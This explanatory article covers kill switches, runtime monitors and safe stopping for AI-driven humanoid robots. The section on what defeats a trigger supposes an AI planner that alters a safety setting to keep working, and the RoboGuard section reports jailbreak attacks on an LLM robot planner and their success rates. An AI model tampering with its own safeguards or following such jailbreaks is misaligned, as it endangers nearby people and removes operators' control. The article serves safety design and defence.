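# Kill switches and tamper-triggered safeguards in humanoid robots

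## What a kill switch in a humanoid robot has to do

A kill switch shuts a machine down immediately in an emergency. It skips the orderly steps that protect the machine from damage during a normal shutdown, and it is simple enough for a panicking bystander to use. Saws, treadmills, speedboats and nuclear reactors all have one in some form. A kill switch is harder to design for a humanoid robot, because the robot moves among people under the direction of an AI and falls over if its power is cut.

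*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid as a robot with a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms, capable hands and two legs, built to use the same doors, stairs and tools as people. Such robots are just starting to enter factories and warehouses. A Wall Street Journal report from mid-2026, carried by Mint, described robots from the Oregon company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. Some humanoids now weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Their makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, though the same report mentions one that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

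Engineers can also build a kill switch that activates without anyone pressing it. It uses a protocol, a written set of rules and limits for the robot's operation. A monitor checks whether the robot has broken the protocol. A trigger stops the robot or locks it out if the monitor detects a violation or there are signs that someone has tampered with the safeguards. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the robot and relies on these safeguards.

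An invented but ordinary example makes the parts easier to follow. A two-legged robot weighing 70 kg moves boxes in a warehouse where people sometimes walk past. Its protocol has five rules:

1. The robot does not walk or swing its arms faster than a set speed.
2. It does not push on anything with more than a set force.
3. It stays inside its permitted zone.
4. It keeps a set distance from people.
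5. It makes no change to its own safety software.

Industrial safety engineers already deal with most of these. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot cells, covers speed monitoring, contact limits, restricted spaces and separation distances (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, which is its closest match to the fifth rule. But the standard applies to workplaces that keep the public out, and it doesn't cover the hazards of robots that travel on mobile platforms, so designers of walking robots can use its headings but can't rely on it to make their robots safe.

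### Stops, switches and interlocks

People use "kill switch" for several things that engineers distinguish. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, for example by pressing the red button on a lathe, and it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Pressing the button usually opens a circuit that is otherwise closed, so a broken wire also stops the lathe instead of disabling the button unnoticed. A sensor or monitor triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when someone reaches through the light beams in front of a metal press.

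A machine with a dead man's switch runs only while a person holds the switch. The lever on a lawnmower's handle is a familiar example. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes the robot version in its technical manual and calls it an "enabling device". It has three positions, and the robot moves only in the middle one. Either letting go or clenching stops the robot, which is sensible because a frightened person may do either.

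An interlock prevents a machine from running until some condition is met. For example, a packaging machine's interlock keeps it from starting while its guard door is open. When part of a fail-safe machine breaks, the machine ends up in a condition that does little or no harm. For example, air pressure holds a truck's brakes off, so when a brake line bursts, springs apply the brakes.

The warehouse robot would need several of these together. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires a protective stop and an independent emergency stop for every robot system. In machinery safety, the automatic stop is the main safeguard and the button supplements it, because a button helps only if somebody has noticed the danger and can reach the button in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps this order in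 its design for a humanoid work cell. In these terms, a trigger that enforces a protocol is a protective stop. If it also prevents the robot from restarting until someone has checked it, it is also an interlock.

### Where in the robot a stop can act

The battery is the lowest layer of a humanoid. It powers the joint drives, which are the motors at the hips, knees, shoulders and other joints, together with the electronics that run them. The next layer is the balance controller, a fast program that reads the robot's tilt and joint positions and keeps correcting the joints so that the robot stays upright. The top layer is the AI that plans. It takes an instruction such as "clear this pallet", interprets the camera images and works out what to lift and where to walk. In newer robots it is often a foundation model, a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and then adapted to many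 tasks. Sensors send data to every layer above the battery.

A stop at the battery or the drives cuts the power. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on software, but it makes a two-legged robot fall.

A stop at the balance controller keeps the motors powered and commands the robot to stop walking and stand. This requires a safe state, the condition the robot must reach after a trigger, in which it endangers nobody. It also requires a fallback controller, a fixed program that takes over from whatever was running and brings the robot to that state. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a fallback controller whose safe state is a stable stand with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body.

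Another option is to stop the planner by withdrawing the task or telling the AI to halt. This is the gentlest method and probably the least useful as a safeguard, because it relies on the software whose misjudgement may have caused the breach.

Parts of the mechanism can sit outside the robot. Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company that Mint mentions, makes controllers that combine readings from several sensors, some of which can be mounted in the workspace instead of on the robot. Fixed arms can use an older device, which OSHA calls a limiting device, to stop the arm at the edge of its allowed space independently of the control program. A steel end stop on a rotating base can do this. A walking robot has no fixed base to attach a stop to, so the third rule of the warehouse protocol has to depend on sensing.

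### From a breach to a standstill

Safety engineers divide an automatic stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a system with these three stages for a Unitree G1, a small Chinese-made humanoid. The robot picked up and dropped a one-inch cube in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain across the open side of the cell detects anyone who steps in. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer built for safety functions, evaluates the signal and sends a stop message by radio. The robot reacts by coming to a balanced stand and stays there until a person clears the cause and acknowledges the stop at a panel. The robot responds the same way if the radio link goes silent.

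In the team's timings, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, its input to the controller 4 to 10, the controller's own cycle 15 to 40, the radio 30 to 39, and reception on the robot 5 to 20. That adds up to roughly a tenth of a second. The body then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual radio delay. If the link took the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it declares the connection lost, the worst case would be nearer 1.3 seconds. Engineers who position light curtains assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could cover about two metres in that time. A warehouse robot that stopped no faster would need a fourth rule that sets at least that distance, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement towards the person.

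When a worker sees a robot drifting towards a colleague and presses a red button, the worker has already detected and judged the problem, so the machine only has to react. The trigger in the warehouse robot has to detect the breach itself. A light curtain can do this because it only has to register whether something is interrupting its beams. Monitoring the robot's distance from people is harder because the sensors have to distinguish a person from a stack of boxes, and a camera can't detect a change to the safety software at all. The monitor can also miss a breach or cause a false trip, which is a stop when the robot has broken no rule.

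Sun and colleagues have built a monitor that triggers the stop automatically. While the robot works, a neural network estimates the probability that the fallback controller could bring it safely to a standstill from its current position. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor starts the stop while a safe one is still possible. The robot can therefore detect one kind of problem itself, but the network does not check whether the robot has left its zone or come too close to someone.

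### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the manual of a Danish maker of robot arms, sets them out:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Off |
| 1 | Controlled stop | Off once the machine is still |
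| 2 | Controlled stop | On |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety electronics develop a fault. ABB, another robot maker, lets the installer choose category 0 or 1 for emergency and protective stops, according to its *Safety manual for robot*. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

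This is awkward for a humanoid, which stands only as long as its motors work. A stop that leaves it standing therefore looks, on a plain reading of the table, like category 2. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their own stop to category 1, but they leave the classification open because it depends on how the robot stops internally and on whether and when its power goes off. A robot that could lower itself to the floor before its motors lost power would fit category 1 better.

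### What can defeat the trigger

A fault, an outside attacker, the robot's own AI, or the people who run the robot can prevent a trigger from working.

Faults are the best understood problem a kill switch has to handle. Sensors fail, wires break and programs hang, and engineers have long designed circuits so that the most common failures stop the machine. This only partly works on a humanoid, because the robot needs a balance controller and motors to carry out the stop. A lost signal can trigger the stop, but the fault may have disabled those parts too.

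An attacker may want to prevent a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one. The radio link in the Siemens cell numbers its messages, times them and attaches a checksum to each, so the receiver can detect messages that arrive late, out of order or corrupted. An attacker can also compute a valid checksum, however, so it does not prove who sent the message. Defences against accidental errors may therefore not stop a deliberate attack.

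The robot's AI is the newest of the four. Mint contrasts older industrial robots, which are "deterministic" and follow fixed rules to a constant result, with AI-driven humanoids, which are "probabilistic". An AI could defeat a trigger unintentionally. A planner with access to the robot's computer and an instruction to clear whatever keeps interrupting its work might change a setting that matters for safety. The protection against this is independence, which means that a fault or action in the AI cannot also disable the trigger. Independence is easy to lose. On the robot that Ding and colleagues used, the program that receives the stop message runs on the same onboard computer as the balance controller, and that computer has no safety rating. A planning AI on that computer would run alongside the last link in the stop chain. Some commercial designs also favour close contact between the AI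 and the safety system. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia said of its new humanoid system that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This may produce better-judged stops, but it also creates a channel between the two that has to be secured.

Operators and their staff also defeat safeguards, usually for convenience. Some boaters fix the kill cord to part of the boat instead of to themselves, and people have died as a result. Many US accident summaries that involve interlocks describe a worker who bypassed one on purpose. OSHA accordingly tells those who evaluate robot systems to check that safeguards are in place and that nobody has disabled them. People can also defeat a safeguard unintentionally. Near Sydney in 2003, a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body held down the dead man's pedal that should have stopped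 the train. A monitor that trips too readily risks being turned off, because a warehouse supervisor whose robot halts several times an hour for no good reason will eventually look for the setting that disables it.

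## Writing rules a machine can check and detecting a breach

A monitor can only compare measurements with limits, so before it can enforce the warehouse protocol, an engineer has to restate each of the five rules as a quantity, choose a sensor for it, set a threshold, and decide how long the robot may stay beyond the threshold before a stop begins. The values in this table are illustrative, but their magnitudes are realistic for a 70 kg robot that carries boxes.

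| Rule | Quantity | Sensor | Threshold | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed | Speed of the torso and of each hand over the floor | Joint sensors, motion sensor in the torso | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s |
| 2. Force | Force at each wrist, minus the weight of the load | Force sensor in the wrist | 100 newtons (the weight of about 10 kg) | 0.01 s |
| 3. Zone | Distance from the robot to the edge of its zone | Laser scanner and a stored map | 0.7 m | 0.1 s |
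| 4. People | Distance from the robot to the nearest person while the robot is moving | Cameras and laser scanner | 3 m | 0.1 s |
| 5. Software | Fingerprint of the safety software | A separate chip that computes the fingerprint | Any difference from the approved value | None; one check at each start and one every minute |

A fingerprint here is a short number computed from the whole of the software. Practically any change to the software produces a different number.

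The 3 metres for people cover how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops, plus a margin for error. If the cameras check ten times a second, up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next check. A robot like the one in the Siemens cell then needs about 0.1 seconds to receive the stop signal and up to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. In those 1.2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres. The robot covers another 0.7 metres if it was walking at 1.0 metre per second and slows down evenly. The total is 2.62 metres, and the remaining 0.38 metres allow for errors in the measured distance. The 0.7 metres in the zone rule is the same distance travelled by the robot.

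The force rule is hard to state precisely. Holding a 15 kg box takes about 150 newtons, so a monitor that compared the raw wrist reading with a 100-newton limit would stop the robot every time it lifted one. Subtracting the box's weight helps only if the monitor has the correct figure. The wrist sensor also can't detect the force when the robot leans on someone with an elbow or a knee.

Nobody could fill in a row of the table for "do not harm anyone", because no sensor measures harm and the same movement can be harmless or terrible depending on what is around it. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, flow and path of the kettle are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Measuring harm would also come too late to prevent it. A carton that the robot stacks badly may fall an hour after the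 robot has left, and a strained back may not hurt until the next morning.

Engineers therefore limit the physical quantities through which a robot usually hurts people, such as speed, force and closeness. These limits allow some dangerous actions and forbid some helpful ones. For example, a robot can balance a heavy carton on the edge of a high shelf without breaking any of the five rules, but it would break the fourth if it reached out to catch a falling worker.

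### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor, even though every quantity in them is measurable. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) found that a monitor that watches a program run and halts it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only rules that meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other runs. A run that has broken the rule must remain in breach whatever happens afterwards. Every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, which means it requires that some definite bad thing never happens.

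One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for it needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. The warehouse zone rule passes the same test because the robot comes within 0.7 metres of the edge at a definite moment.

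A monitor can never detect a breach of the rule that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service, because the service might still come, however long the customer has waited. The same is true of a warehouse rule such as "the robot eventually puts back every box it has moved out of its way". A box may block the aisle all afternoon without the robot having broken that rule.

Adding a deadline, say ten minutes, creates a definite moment of breach, but a stop still cannot enforce the rule. If the monitor halts the robot after nine minutes, the box stays in the aisle and the deadline passes anyway. Schneider makes this point about a limit on waiting time measured in seconds, since stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. A stop can therefore enforce only the rules that a motionless robot keeps. This is why the fourth row of the table applies only "while the robot is moving".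 Without that condition, a person who walked up to a stationary robot would put it in breach of the rule to keep 3 metres away from people, and the monitor would have nothing left to stop.

Because each run must be judged by itself, a monitor can't check some secrecy rules. Suppose the warehouse had a rule that the robot's route must not reveal which customer's order it was carrying. Whether a route reveals this depends on the routes the robot would have taken with other orders, which a monitor watching only the current trip can't observe.

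Schneider's monitor halts a program before the forbidden step, but a walking robot keeps moving for about a second after the monitor intervenes. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than the one people care about, for example by stopping the robot 0.7 metres before the edge so that it never crosses it. Schneider shows that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one as well. However, the monitor also halts runs that would not have broken the looser rule. In the extreme case it forbids everything, and the robot keeps the four rules about movement by never moving.

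He also shows that several rules can be enforced together if each has its own monitor and any monitor can halt the machine. The warehouse operator could therefore check force with a simple circuit in the wrist, distance with a camera computer and the software fingerprint with a separate chip. But a formal rule covers only what its writers thought of. A ban on sending messages works only if they have found every way the program can send one, including ways buried deep in the system. Similarly, a limit on force must cover every part of the robot that can press on someone, including the elbow and the knee.

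*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, a later paper by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, found that the original conditions were slightly too broad, because a monitor must also be able to compute its verdict. The paper distinguishes between enforcement that fails because the monitor cannot observe the relevant events and enforcement that fails because the monitor observes them but lacks the computing power to reach a verdict in time. "Do not harm anyone" mostly fails for the first reason. The rule has the right logical form, since an injury is a definite bad event, and a monitor could enforce it if something detected that an injury was about to happen.

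### Whether a monitor has to predict harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide in advance, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The paper applies this to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond the best human minds. This well-known result might seem to rule out writing safety rules that a machine can check.

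The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would determine whether T finishes. A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem for every program.

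Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. They assume that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* using Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's proof to every non-trivial property of what programs do. They conclude that designers should build guarantees into an AI's architecture instead of testing for them afterwards, including a guarantee that the AI always halts. A halting guarantee is not enough for a humanoid, which would fall if its program ended mid-step.

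*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepts the proof but disputes its implications. The proof rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need answers about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved useful facts about real software, including an operating system, by writing it so that a proof is possible. CSER adds that a designer can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate answers remain possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never reaches zero.

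A runtime monitor avoids the theorem differently, because it doesn't have to predict what the AI will eventually do. Hamlen and colleagues explain that a check that accepts or rejects a program before it starts can enforce only properties that some procedure can always decide in finite time. A monitor can observe the program as it runs and look a limited number of steps ahead. The warehouse monitor has to check whether a hand is moving faster than 1.0 metre per second, which is a comparison of two numbers and always finishes.

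The monitor still has to forecast the body's motion, because the body takes time to stop, but only for about a second ahead. It can calculate what would happen if the AI gave the worst command it could before the next check and the fallback controller, whose behaviour engineers can study beforehand, then took over. The calculation requires the robot's speed, braking and balance, but no information about the AI's reasoning. This seems sufficient to answer the theorem as an objection to triggers. It does not solve the problem of the badly stacked carton, because a monitor for speed, force and distance cannot detect harm that stays within the limits.

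### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor repeats the same few steps many times a second. It reads the sensors and rejects readings that are physically impossible. It compares each remaining reading with its limit, counts how long the reading has been over, and sends the stop signal when the allowed time runs out. It also stops the robot if readings fail to arrive. The main attraction of such a program is that it can be short enough for an engineer to test every branch.

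Factories have long used a fixed distance limit. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) says that machines traditionally shut down completely when a person gets too close. This is safe, but it stalls production and keeps people and machines from working together. Someone who regularly walks past a warehouse robot just inside the limit would stop it every time.

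Slowing the robot down lowers the threshold more if the robot also stops sooner. At 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.0, the robot's part of the stopping sum shrinks from 0.7 metres to about 0.1, but the person still covers 1.92 metres if the stop takes as long as before. If the robot stopped in 0.3 seconds, like the quickest stops in the Siemens cell, the whole delay would be 0.5 seconds and the person would cover 0.8 metres. The threshold could then drop from 3 metres to about 1.3.

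In practice a neural network usually picks out the people in the camera images, so the monitor for the fourth rule contains its own learned component, even though the comparison with 3 metres is trivial. Most of the difficulty is in making that component's output reliable. Samuel Reeves, the chief executive of Fort Robotics, said in an article carried by Mint that the aim is to supply a person's location and pose in a form reliable enough for the robot to use in safety decisions.

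### A simple controller behind a complex one

A fixed limit has to suit the worst case, so it is too strict most of the time. The Simplex design, which engineers first developed for control systems that run untrusted new software, is more flexible. It has three parts: a complex controller that does the job well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that can do little except keep the machine safe, and a switch between them. In a humanoid, the AI would be the complex controller and the fallback controller would be the simple one.

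In each cycle, the AI proposes a command. The switch works out where the robot could be at the end of the cycle if it carried out the command, then checks whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to its safe state from there. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once, while it can still bring the robot to that state.

A Simplex switch lets a slow robot work closer to the edge of its zone than a fixed limit does. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second travels 0.7 metres before stopping from full speed, but only about 0.23 metres from half speed. A fixed limit triggers a stop 0.7 metres from the edge at any speed, whereas a Simplex switch would let the robot at half speed get almost half a metre closer. The design's safety depends only on the switch and the simple controller, so it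 holds however complicated the AI is and even when the AI is wrong.

The Simplex design depends on knowing when its simple controller can recover, and this is its weak point in a humanoid. An engineer can calculate the set of recoverable positions and speeds for a cart with brakes, but for a humanoid the set depends on where the feet are, how far the body leans and what the hands are carrying. Nobody has a neat formula for that set, so Sun and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether a stop would succeed, which means the proof that made the Simplex design attractive rests partly on an estimate.

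### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch either leaves the AI in charge or removes it. A control barrier function lets a monitor correct the AI's commands a little at a time instead. The designer writes a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must keep at least 1 metre from a standing person, $h$ can simply be the distance minus 1 metre. The monitor then allows only commands for which

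$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the robot may use up its safety margin, but it has to do so more slowly as the margin shrinks.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a robot 3 metres from the person has a margin of 2 metres and may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at 2 metres, 0.1 at 1.2 metres, and zero at 1 metre. Even if the robot always approaches as fast as the inequality permits, its margin decays exponentially, as $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, and never reaches zero. This proves that the robot stays on the safe side, provided that $h$ is right and the motors deliver what the monitor commands.

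When the AI's command satisfies the inequality, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the nearest command that does. If the AI commands the robot to walk at 1.0 metres per second towards someone 2 metres away, the robot walks at 0.5 instead. The robot keeps working and nobody has to reset it, so this approach causes far fewer interruptions than a fixed limit.

The conditions in the proof are hard for a humanoid to meet, though. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second also uses up the margin. Once they are closer than 4.2 metres, the inequality can hold only if the robot backs away, and in a narrow aisle it may have nowhere to go. Balance also limits braking, since a robot that brakes too sharply may topple. The designer can write a second barrier function for balance, but there may be moments when no command satisfies both. The monitor must then use a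 different response, usually a stop.

### Checking a plan before the robot acts

Barrier functions and similar tools often need exact specifications and a known environment. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty in robots that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a request into a list of actions such as "go to the loading bay". Whether that action is safe depends on what is in the loading bay that day. Refusals trained into such a model have failed in tests, as Barez reports, so they are no substitute for a monitor. Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, which checks the list of actions before the robot carries it out.

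RoboGuard uses a second language model that never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction can't reach it directly. Before the robot starts, a designer gives this model a description of the robot and a few general rules. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that may be hazardous. While the robot works, it updates a map of places and objects, which the model also receives. The model reasons step by step about what each rule means in that place and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements that use terms such as "never" and "until". For example, "avoid hazardous areas" might become "never go to region 2".

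An ordinary program then turns the formal rules into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, much like Schneider's monitor for file reads and messages. The program feeds the planned actions into the automaton one at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may follow the plan; otherwise, the robot gets a plan derived from the safety rules. The halting problem does not arise because the program checks a short, finite list of actions rather than arbitrary code.

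The team tested RoboGuard with a planner based on the language model GPT-4o. They wrote each of seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, in ten different ways. They ran all 70 wordings in three simulated settings, which gave 210 trials for each method of attack. RoboPAIR, in the table below, is a program that searches for wordings that get past a model's refusals.

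| Test in simulation | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request put directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful request inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful request reworded by RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The researchers also ran 35 harmful requests on a real robot, a Clearpath Jackal. RoboPAIR's wordings succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. The robot completed all ten safe tasks in both cases. In one trial, the planner was instructed to find and collide with a person. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map contained no people, then imposed a rule against approaching as soon as someone appeared.

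These improvements are large but fall far short of what people expect of an emergency stop. At a 2.3% success rate, about one attack in 43 still works. No failures in 35 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The Jackal also has wheels, so the tests don't cover what happens when a humanoid has to abandon a plan in mid-stride.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the automaton stage always enforces the formal rules it receives. The failures come from the language model that writes those rules. In some trials, it had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In one set of tests, the rate of successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the team switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. A badly corrupted map would also lead to unsafe plans, regardless of the rules.

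RoboGuard also works more slowly than the rest of the monitor. Each check takes one query of about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. That takes little enough computation to repeat as the plan changes, but it is far too slow for the hundredth of a second that the force rule allows. The warehouse robot would need limits on its movements as well as a check on its plans, because its arm could swing into someone while carrying out a safe plan to take a box to shelf 12.

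### Halos and cameras outside the robot

A monitor can also use sensors that the robot doesn't carry. NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026 as a safety system that extends from the chip to the software. The account below is the vendor's own, and NVIDIA's technical description gives no rates for missed people or false trips.

In the part of Halos that handles outside cameras, software tracks people and vehicles across several views and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area. Another program monitors image quality and raises an alarm if something blocks a lens, a connection drops or the light changes too much for reliable tracking. A third program combines the events, discards any that arrive late and forwards only those with high enough confidence. A program with a fixed list of states makes the final decision. It runs apart from the AI, on a section of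 the chip with its own power supply and clock, and can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute the robot's own safety functions.

NVIDIA illustrates muting with a self-driving forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's onboard sensors wrongly register the trailer walls and the cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the outside cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, Halos mutes the onboard safety system and the forklift works at full speed. The onboard system comes back on as soon as a worker steps into the area or the image quality drops. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

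Muting gives up a useful property that Schneider found in combined monitors. When every monitor can only stop the machine, a fault in an extra monitor causes unnecessary stops at worst. But if the camera system can switch off the forklift's own sensors, a person the cameras miss also loses the protection those sensors would have given. The confidence threshold can also do harm, because the program that discards doubtful sightings may discard a worker in the shadow of the trailer. Falling back to the onboard system is the right default, but it works only if the image-quality monitor detects the problem.

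Agility's robot Digit will be the first test for humanoids. The company is building NVIDIA's hardware and software into Digit's system for detecting people. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is examining the safety software before an outside body decides on final certification.

### False trips

All of these monitors will cause some false trips, and even a tiny error rate adds up because they check so often. At ten checks a second, a monitor makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, each robot averages 0.29 false trips per shift, and a warehouse with 100 robots averages about 29.

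Real breaches are much rarer. Suppose a robot truly breaks a rule once in 10,000 shifts and the monitor catches 99% of breaches. That gives 0.000099 justified stops per shift against 0.288 false ones:

$$\frac{0.000099}{0.000099 + 0.288} \approx 0.03\%$$

About one stop in 2,900 is real. A supervisor who has learned from experience to assume that a stop is a false alarm would be right almost every time, which is how people come to bypass safeguards. For half of all stops to be real, the monitor could give only about one false alarm in three billion checks. These figures are for a single rule. Four monitors of this quality, one each for speed, force, zone and people, would together produce more than one false trip per robot per shift.

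The usual remedy for false alarms is to confirm a reading before stopping the robot. If the monitor waits for two consecutive alarms, and errors in successive checks are independent, the chance of both being false alarms is one in a million million. False stops then fall to about one in 3.5 million shifts, and more than 99% of stops are real. The extra check delays the stop by 0.1 seconds. In that time a person walks 16 centimetres and the robot 10, so the 3-metre threshold has to grow by about 26 centimetres. The monitor may also miss a breach that lasts for only one check.

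Almost all of this gain depends on errors being independent from one check to the next, which is rarely true of real sensors. Glare on a lens or a coat on a hook that looks like a person will cause a false alarm at the next check as well as the first. If one false alarm in a hundred persists until the next check, two-step confirmation leaves about 0.003 false trips per shift, and only about 3% of stops are real. That is still a hundred times better than before, but far below the 99% from the simple calculation. Without confirmation, persistent errors have one small advantage, because a burst of twenty consecutive false alarms causes one stop instead of twenty.

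Checks by different kinds of sensor are closer to independent than repeated checks by the same one. A common arrangement in industry uses three sensors and stops the machine when any two detect a breach. If each sensor gives one false alarm in a million checks and misses 1% of breaches, and all three err independently, this arrangement gives about three false alarms in a trillion checks and misses only 0.03% of breaches, without waiting for another check. Every robot needs two more sensors, and the three must fail for different reasons, because sensors with a shared weakness, such as three cameras behind the same dusty window, would mostly be wrong at the same time.

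## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

On most machines, a trigger only has to cut the power. A lathe or a conveyor is dangerous because a motor drives it, so without electricity it soon stops and stays still. Builders cut the power with a contactor, a heavy switch that a small current holds closed against a spring. A stop signal, a broken wire or a blackout interrupts the current, and the spring opens the switch. Because the contacts can weld together and leave the motor running, designers put two contactors in series and check after each stop that both have opened.

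A two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, just as a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load in a blackout. Even when standing still, a humanoid is safe only while its sensors, balance program and motors all work. Machinery standards, however, assume that a machine without power is safe and stays safe without any energy or computation. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

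The fall can be serious. Digit 5, Agility's newest humanoid, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled stiffly, like a pole with its weight spread evenly along its length, its head would hit the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.81} \approx 7.3 \text{ m/s}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is the robot's height. That is about 26 km/h. Limp legs would buckle, so a real fall might be slower, but 129 kg would still come down on anyone underneath. Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop may be more dangerous for a walking humanoid than whatever prompted it. His company sells controllers for more gradual responses, so he has an interest in the argument, but he is right about the mechanics.

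Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit stop gently without falling. Even with these changes, Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

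### Choosing how to stop

A humanoid will probably need several of the reactions in this table, because each suits a different situation.

| Reaction | What must keep working | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Only the switch | The robot is already down, or its computer has failed | A fall |
| Balanced standstill | Sensors, balance controller, motors | A person passes a healthy robot | A fall if a part fails during the stop |
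| Kneeling or sitting | The same parts, until the robot is down | A person stays nearby, or the stop will be long | Movement on the way down |
| Controlled collapse | Enough joints to steer the fall | The robot can't recover its balance | Hitting someone right beside it |
| Arms disabled, legs active | Sensors, balance controller, leg motors | The hands are the main hazard | A dropped load |
| Permanent disabling | The part that does the damage | The robot is at rest and must not restart | A false trip that costs a robot |

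A humanoid still needs a way to cut its power, because no other stop works after its computer has failed completely. On a walking robot, cutting power makes sense only when a fall would do less harm than letting the robot continue, for example when its arms are thrashing and nobody is close enough for it to fall on. A power cut is much safer on a robot with wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a California company described in Mint, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and this low center of mass keeps them upright.

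A robot coming to a balanced standstill has to control how sharply it brakes. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too sharply can disturb a humanoid's balance more than its controller can correct, so a harder stop is not always safer. The time the robot needs to stop depends on where it is in its step. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot down somewhere that lets it come to rest. It then has to keep balancing for as long as the stop lasts, and a software fault, a lost sensor signal or a push can still make it fall.

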